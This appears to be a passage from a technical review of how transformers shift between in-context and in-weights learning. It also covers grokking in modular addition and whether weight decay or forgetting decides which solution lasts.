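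In their Omniglot task, every character has the label 0 or 1. The prompt shows two labeled drawings, one of them of the query's character, and each label shown is correct with probability ρ. At every training step, each character keeps its label with probability γ, and stability is $\alpha = 2\gamma - 1$. In the second task, the network sees ten noisy points from a sine curve and predicts another point. The curve's height and horizontal shift, together called $\theta$, change at every step:

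$$\theta_t = \alpha\,\theta_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,\tilde\theta_t$$

where $\tilde\theta_t$ is a fresh random draw.

They trained four-layer transformers for 50,000 steps in 273 configurations, with three seeds each. To see which strategy a network used, they gave it prompts that contradicted the current training task and measured its error against both possible answers:

$$S_{ICL} = \frac{E_{IWL}}{E_{ICL} + E_{IWL}}$$

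A value near 1 means that the network follows the prompt, and a value near 0 means that it follows its weights.

By the end of training, changing tasks with reliable prompts had mostly produced ICL, and stable tasks had mostly produced IWL. But when the Omniglot prompts were always correct, ICL remained dominant even if the labels never changed. This seems to contradict the 2023 result, in which ICL faded under the same conditions, but the length of training may explain the difference. Ku and colleagues trained on 6.4 million sequences, compared with up to 1.6 billion in 2023. Even in the small 2025 network, ICL was still present after 6.4 million sequences and faded later.

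The order of the strategies depended on the task. Networks trained on Omniglot with stable labels began with ICL and moved to IWL, while those trained on sine curves with a stability of 0.8 did the reverse. Ku and colleagues explain this by the *learning cost* of each strategy. Attention can easily match two drawings, but memorizing 1,623 labels takes a long time. A network can learn one typical sine curve quickly, but fitting a new curve to ten points requires a more complicated computation.

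In the sine task, greater stability also makes the curves more alike, because the update formula averages old and new values. The paper does not discuss this effect. At a stability of 0.8, the height and shift have only one ninth of the variance that they have at 0, so a single typical curve is a good guess whether or not successive curves are related. The early success of IWL may come from this lack of variety rather than from stability itself. The Omniglot task does not have this problem, because about half the characters have each label at any level of stability.

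### Measuring and changing the learning cost

Ku and colleagues measure the learning cost by *prequential codelength*, the total loss on each new piece of data before the network has trained on it:

$$L(D) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(y_t \mid x_t; \theta_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta_{t-1}$ is the network's weights after the earlier data. In practice, the measure was the total loss over all 50,000 steps. The total for ICL came from tasks that changed completely at every step, with prompts that were always right. The total for IWL came from tasks that never changed, with prompts that were of little or no use. ICL had the lower total loss on Omniglot and IWL had the lower total loss on sine curves. In each case, the strategy with the lower total loss was the one that came first.

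Measuring each strategy alone doesn't show whether learning one makes the other easier to learn. In the two-layer Omniglot network, ICL shares a layer with CIWL, so ICL measured alone would have looked much harder to learn than it was on ordinary data.

Ku and colleagues also reduced the number of characters from 1,623 to 100, which directly lowers the amount of data a network must process to see them all. On average, a network needs about 13,000 randomly chosen characters before it has seen all 1,623 at least once, but only about 520 to see all 100. With a stability of 0.999 and prompts that were right 95 percent of the time, networks trained on 1,623 characters showed an early preference for ICL, while those trained on 100 started with IWL ($S_{ICL}$ below 0.2) and later switched to ICL.

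This is good evidence that the difficulty of memorization affects which strategy comes first. The reason the networks later switched to ICL is less clear. At this stability, each character's label changes about once every 2,000 steps, so the network has to keep updating what it has memorized. The learning rate also fell for most of training, which would have made these updates slower and the prompt more useful. Training with a constant learning rate would show whether the switch depends on this decline.

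### The Baldwin effect

The evolutionary comparison also suggests how early ICL might act as a scaffold. In biology, the *Baldwin effect* is the idea that flexible individuals can speed up the evolution of a fixed trait. Animals that learn a useful behavior survive to have descendants, which can then evolve the behavior as an instinct. Ku and colleagues ask whether early ICL might similarly speed up the learning of in-weights solutions to complex tasks, but they did not test this.

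The experiment that blocked ICL in the two-layer Omniglot network counts against the suggestion for that task. But the Baldwin effect should matter most when a partly correct solution brings little benefit, whereas each label the network memorizes reduces the loss a little. The result therefore doesn't settle whether ICL helps on tasks where the in-weights solution has to form all at once.

The fading of ICL on a stable task isn't evidence for the Baldwin effect either. It resembles *genetic assimilation*, in which a fixed response replaces a flexible one, so that a trait that first needed an environmental trigger later appears without it. The Baldwin effect also requires the flexible response to have sped up this replacement.

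### Grokking removes an early memorizing solution

In *grokking*, a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later, often abruptly, learns to solve new ones. The memorizing solution fades, which is the reverse of what happens when in-context learning gives way to recall.

In the classic analysis, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, in which sums start again from 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs, with a weight decay of 1. The network soon got every training pair right but did poorly on the others until about 10,000 passes through the data.

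The general solution turns addition into rotation. The network represents each number as an angle on a circle, combines the angles of $a$ and $b$, and scores each possible answer $c$ by a sum of terms of the form

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right)$$

All of these terms are largest when $c$ is the correct answer. The main network used five values of $k$. Removing the corresponding frequencies reduced its performance to chance, while removing the other 95 percent of frequencies slightly improved it.

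Because Nanda and colleagues knew these frequencies, they could track the general solution before it affected test accuracy. The network memorized the training pairs during roughly the first 1,400 passes. From then until about pass 9,400, the general solution, a rotation mechanism, grew while the memorizing solution still interfered with answers to new pairs. Weight decay then removed the memorizing parts, and test accuracy jumped. Without regularization, this network did not grok.

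In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), Kataria measured how the timing depends on the settings in 384 configurations of a simple feed-forward network. The time until generalization was roughly proportional to

$$H^{-0.27}\,D^{-2.04}\,\eta^{-0.50}\,\lambda^{-0.64}$$

where $H$ is the network's width, $D$ the amount of data, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\lambda$ the weight decay. Doubling the weight decay shortened the wait by about 36 percent, while doubling the data shortened it by about 76 percent. The formula explains 73 percent of the variation and does not hold at every strength, since there was a sharp boundary near a weight decay of 1.0 between networks that grokked and networks that did not.

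The general solution can also fade. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports that test accuracy fell substantially when training continued long after grokking. In the feed-forward network, adding weight decay made the fall smaller. Weight decay seems to affect both when the general solution arrives and how long it lasts.

### Whether memorization helps

The memorizing solution forms early and later disappears, so it would be a scaffold if it also helped the general solution form. The experiments by Nanda and colleagues show only that it came first. It could even hinder the general solution, because a network that already gets every training example right has little error left to learn a better method from.

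*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) proves that, once a network fits its training data, further training with weight decay approximately minimizes the size of the weights while still fitting the data. Memorization might therefore help by providing the starting point for this minimization. But the proof only covers training after memorization and doesn't include a comparison with a network that never memorized, so memorization might be an unnecessary step.

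*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) finds that a smooth activation function helps grokking only if weight decay is weak enough to allow memorization. This doesn't establish that memorization is necessary, because weight decay strong enough to prevent it can also prevent other kinds of learning, as it did in the Omniglot network.

*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies delayed generalization in a linear network that is too simple to memorize its random data. With few samples, the network got stuck after learning one of two patterns, and its error on new data stayed well above its training error. Both errors then fell abruptly as it learned the second pattern. A long delay before generalization therefore does not require memorization. However, the paper suggests that "grokking" may cover several different processes,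 so memorization could still help in modular addition.

Memorized facts can be useful to language models later. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) first trained models to memorize facts linked by a meaningless token, then fine-tuned them to give that token a meaning. Afterward, the models could generalize from what they had memorized. But this ability draws on the memorized facts, so they are part of it rather than a temporary scaffold.

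Evidence from ordinary pretraining concerns only timing. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) finds that a language model memorizes different training samples at different times, and that its performance on related benchmarks usually improves after a delay. The delay is longer for harder data that the model memorizes later. The model does not grok all at once. Memorization may support the later improvement, or both may depend on continued training.

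### Does one rule cover all the cases?

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, propose that weight decay strengthens the solution that needs smaller weights for the same performance. Memorizing takes larger weights as the training set grows, so a general method eventually needs smaller weights than memorizing does. They suggest that this also explains why L2 regularization preserved in-context learning. The penalty would favor the general method in both cases, even though it removes the early solution in grokking and keeps it in the Omniglot network.

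The rule becomes more precise if it includes the difference in loss. Let $\ell$ be a solution's loss on the training data and $N$ the sum of its squared weights. The early solution has the lower total loss if

$$\lambda\,(N_{late} - N_{early}) > \ell_{early} - \ell_{late}$$

Suppose the later solution has a loss 0.01 lower but a sum of squared weights 500 higher. The early solution then has a lower total of loss plus weight penalty at any penalty strength above 0.00002. The table compares this rule with the experiments.

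| Network | Penalty | Result | Does the rule fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-layer Omniglot network | All weights, moderate strength | ICL stays | Yes, if ICL needs smaller weights |
| Same network | Attention layers only | ICL fades | Yes, if recall depends mainly on other layers |
| Same network | Feed-forward layers only | ICL lasts better | Yes, if recall depends mainly on these layers |
| One-layer network of Nguyen and Reddy | Weights that control copying | ICL fades | Yes, the penalty makes copying expensive |
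| Modular addition | All weights | Memorization fades | Yes, if rotation needs smaller weights |
| Artificial grammar | Weight decay raised from 0.01 to 0.1 | Structural ICL still fades | Unclear |

The rule fits most rows, but often only if we assume which solution has the lower penalty. Regularization preserved ICL in one network and removed it in another, so the presence of a penalty isn't enough to predict the outcome. Unless researchers measure the penalty on each solution separately, the rule can explain almost any result after the fact.

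The grammar experiment's result has at least two possible explanations. Either weight decay of 0.1 was too weak to change the outcome, or structural ICL may not reduce the weight penalty, because unseen tokens never occur in ordinary training and a network that fails on them can fit the data with an equally low penalty. Active forgetting instead makes structural ICL necessary for low training loss.

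Several results also show that one solution can replace another without a penalty. A more specialized strategy replaced ridge regression without weight decay, and matching drawings made ICL last with no change to the penalty. The inequality can explain these cases through the difference in loss. It less easily explains the result in *When Data Falls Short* (2025), which reports grokking on modular arithmetic without weight decay and while the weights were growing. This result shows that grokking doesn't require weight decay. It doesn't refute the idea that general solutions need smaller weights than memorizing ones at the same loss, because the paper compares the final weights only with the initial ones.

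Even where the rule works, it compares two finished solutions, so it can predict which one will last but not whether the one that fades helped the other form.

### What is missing for large language models

None of these studies varied weight decay throughout the pretraining of a large language model and tracked whether an early in-context strategy survived. Singh and colleagues used word vectors from LLaMA models, but as inputs to small networks trained on an artificial labeling task. They also cite earlier work in which weight decay helped language models only late in training, perhaps when ICL would otherwise have faded. The connection to ICL is a guess, because weight decay can improve a model for many other reasons.

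Forgetting can also give a finished language model an ability it lacks, at least on one simple task. Anand and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 large on Wikipedia text for 2,000 steps, replacing about 10 percent of the tokens with random embeddings at each step and then restoring the original embedding table. Accuracy on syllogisms with an unseen token rose from 2 to 92.7 percent, while accuracy on ordinary syllogisms fell only from 93.3 to 92.3 percent. Ordinary fine-tuning left accuracy on unseen tokens far below chance. Nobody has yet shown whether resets during large-scale pretraining would keep the early ability from fading, or how much they would weaken the model's other skills.
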